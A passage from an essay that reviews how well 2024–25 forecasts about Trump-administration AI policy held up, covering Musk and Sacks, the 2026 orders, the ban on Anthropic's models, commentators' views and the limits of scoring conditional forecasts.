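The forecasts were most clearly wrong about Musk's role. The Stimson Center thought he might have more influence than Sacks, and the Center for AI Policy said most of Trump's allies in technology opposed regulation, with Musk the main exception. Musk left the government in May 2025, while Sacks kept his post for almost another year. Musk also reportedly joined Sacks in lobbying against the order on new models before Trump signed it. The LessWrong volunteers had guessed that Musk would eventually fall out of favour,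 and they were right for a while. But by September 2026 he was back at the White House for the signing of the accord, as the head of SpaceX, one of the companies it covers (TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026)).

### Whether policy became harder to predict

Murray's claim that uncertainty would rise seems to fit 2026 well. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) described a single month of AI policy as "a blur of zigs and zags". The administration delayed an order on new models, then issued a weaker one that ruled out licensing. It then used export controls in a way that critics compared to licensing, but dropped them within three weeks.

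But Mythos would have surprised a Harris administration too, so we can attribute the instability to the Trump administration only if we find reversals that new technology can't explain.

The delay in May is a good candidate. Trump said he didn't want to threaten the lead over China, yet he signed a version of the same order a few weeks later, when the rivalry with China was much the same. The end of the ban is less clear. According to Tech Policy Press, Lutnick wrote in the letter that first eased it that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for trusted partners. If Anthropic had improved its safeguards, easing the ban was a sensible response to new information, but if little had changed, the ban may have been a mistake.

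The government's motive is also in doubt. Just Security reports that nobody has explained why the ban covered only Anthropic's models, and that some people linked it to an existing quarrel between the government and Anthropic. The Department of War had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. If the quarrel was the reason for the ban, the ban is a poor guide to how the government would treat an equally dangerous model from a company it had no quarrel with.

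One sequence of events is weak evidence about how erratic a government is. If an erratic government would change course this sharply in 60% of cases and a steady one in 20%, someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now be 75% confident that this government is erratic. But if a model like Mythos would cause even a steady government to change course this sharply in 40% of cases, they should be only 60% confident.

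The administration's aims have also been much steadier than its methods. It wanted American companies to stay ahead and avoided mandatory safety rules in 2025, in the June order and in the September accord. Anyone who predicted those two things in January 2025 has been right nearly all the time. Predicting which official would be in charge or which tool they would use was far harder. Sacks was the main adviser until March 2026, Lutnick signed the letters in June, and in October Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, became the president's chief official for AI.

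This weakens Murray's claim without refuting it. A company planning its next product needs to know whether the government might take it offline, a risk hardly anyone would have considered in early 2026. For a forecaster of AI risk, it matters more whether the government will ever require companies to slow down or make their models safer. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the United States would make safety checks mandatory before the end of Trump's term, and two years of that term remain.

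### What critics and defenders say now

Critics of the administration disagree about what it did wrong. In August 2026 the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that after the June ban the supposedly "voluntary" review of new models had become a licensing system in practice. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but calls this system arbitrary because it acts after a release and has no clear standard. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* is closer to the administration's original position and objects that officials now treat AI like a weapon.

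People who agree with Transformer would want clearer and stronger powers over AI companies, while people who agree with Out of Control would want weaker ones. Their shared dislike of the ban therefore doesn't show that it made AI more dangerous.

Other critics say the government has done too little. The Atlantic called the June order "relatively toothless" because most large AI companies had already agreed to let the government test their models. It also pointed to deep cuts at the federal agency that helps defend the country against hackers. The Week's *Where does the Trump administration really stand on AI?*, which collects these opinions, adds that many people doubt the agency can still help banks and utilities prepare for attacks that use AI. If they are right, the administration has made it harder for attackers to get the best hacking tools but left their targets less protected.

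Scott Kupor, one of the task force's leaders, rejects the charge that the government is inattentive. In Curi (2026), *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, he argues that detailed rules would soon be out of date and could do unintended harm. He and other officials also believe that, under securities law, audits and reports to company boards carry legal consequences comparable to those of ordinary regulation. A board that ignored an auditor's warning could face lawsuits from investors.

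Kupor is right that AI moves quickly. The models that caused the alarm in 2026 hardly resembled those of 2024, and a law written for the older ones might have required tests for the wrong dangers. But Congress could let an agency update its tests as models change, so this is a better argument against rigid rules than against rules in general. The argument about securities law will be easier to judge once auditors have reported and boards have had to respond. It applies best to harms that would cost investors money, and a company might accept a small chance of a disaster that would mainly harm people other than its investors.

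Casey Newton of Platformer supported the change of course but thought the administration should have taken the dangers seriously from the start. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, welcomed the June order because it set out a structure and a process in writing for the first time.

Part of the close cooperation that Dean Ball hoped for in his November 2024 essay, *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, has happened. The government has since reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before release. Hammond had expected a party acting on principle to see the danger coming, but the reviews came after a model had shown dangerous abilities. By June 2026 Ball wanted to go further, and he and Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, called for mandatory audits of developers' safety claims by independent bodies under government oversight.

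### Why the right actions don't give the net effect

Forecasters can correctly predict what a government does and still disagree about whether it made AI safer. Suppose two people in 2024 both gave a 95% chance that Trump would repeal Biden's order if elected, and no chance that Harris would. One thought the order lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, while the other thought it raised the risk by 0.2 points by distracting safety researchers with paperwork. The first therefore expected the chance of repeal under Trump to raise the risk by about 0.48 points, and the second expected it to lower the risk by 0.19. Both get the same excellent score for predicting the repeal.

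A forecaster who expected Musk to make Trump cautious about AI got the politics wrong, but could still turn out to be right that AI risk is lower under Trump, for instance because Mythos made him cautious instead.

We would also need to know what Harris would have done. The June 2026 order looks like a step towards safety compared with the policies of January 2025, but Saif Khan, a technology adviser under Biden, said the Biden administration had already been doing voluntary testing of models before release. Harris would probably have kept that testing, since the Swift Centre's panel gave her only a 1.2% chance of revoking Biden's order in her first 100 days. Compared with a Harris presidency, the June order may therefore have reduced the risk by little or nothing, and the gap of more than a year before it may have raised the risk. It's much less clear that Harris would have taken the models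 away from everyone for any length of time, as the June ban did.

A conditional forecast that covers both candidates can be checked only for the one who wins. Before the election, Metaculus asked how likely China was to invade Taiwan under each outcome, and forecasters answered 26% if Trump won and 20% if he lost. When Trump won, Metaculus annulled the second forecast. Whether China invades will be some evidence about the 26% forecast, but we can't test whether the six-point gap was right.
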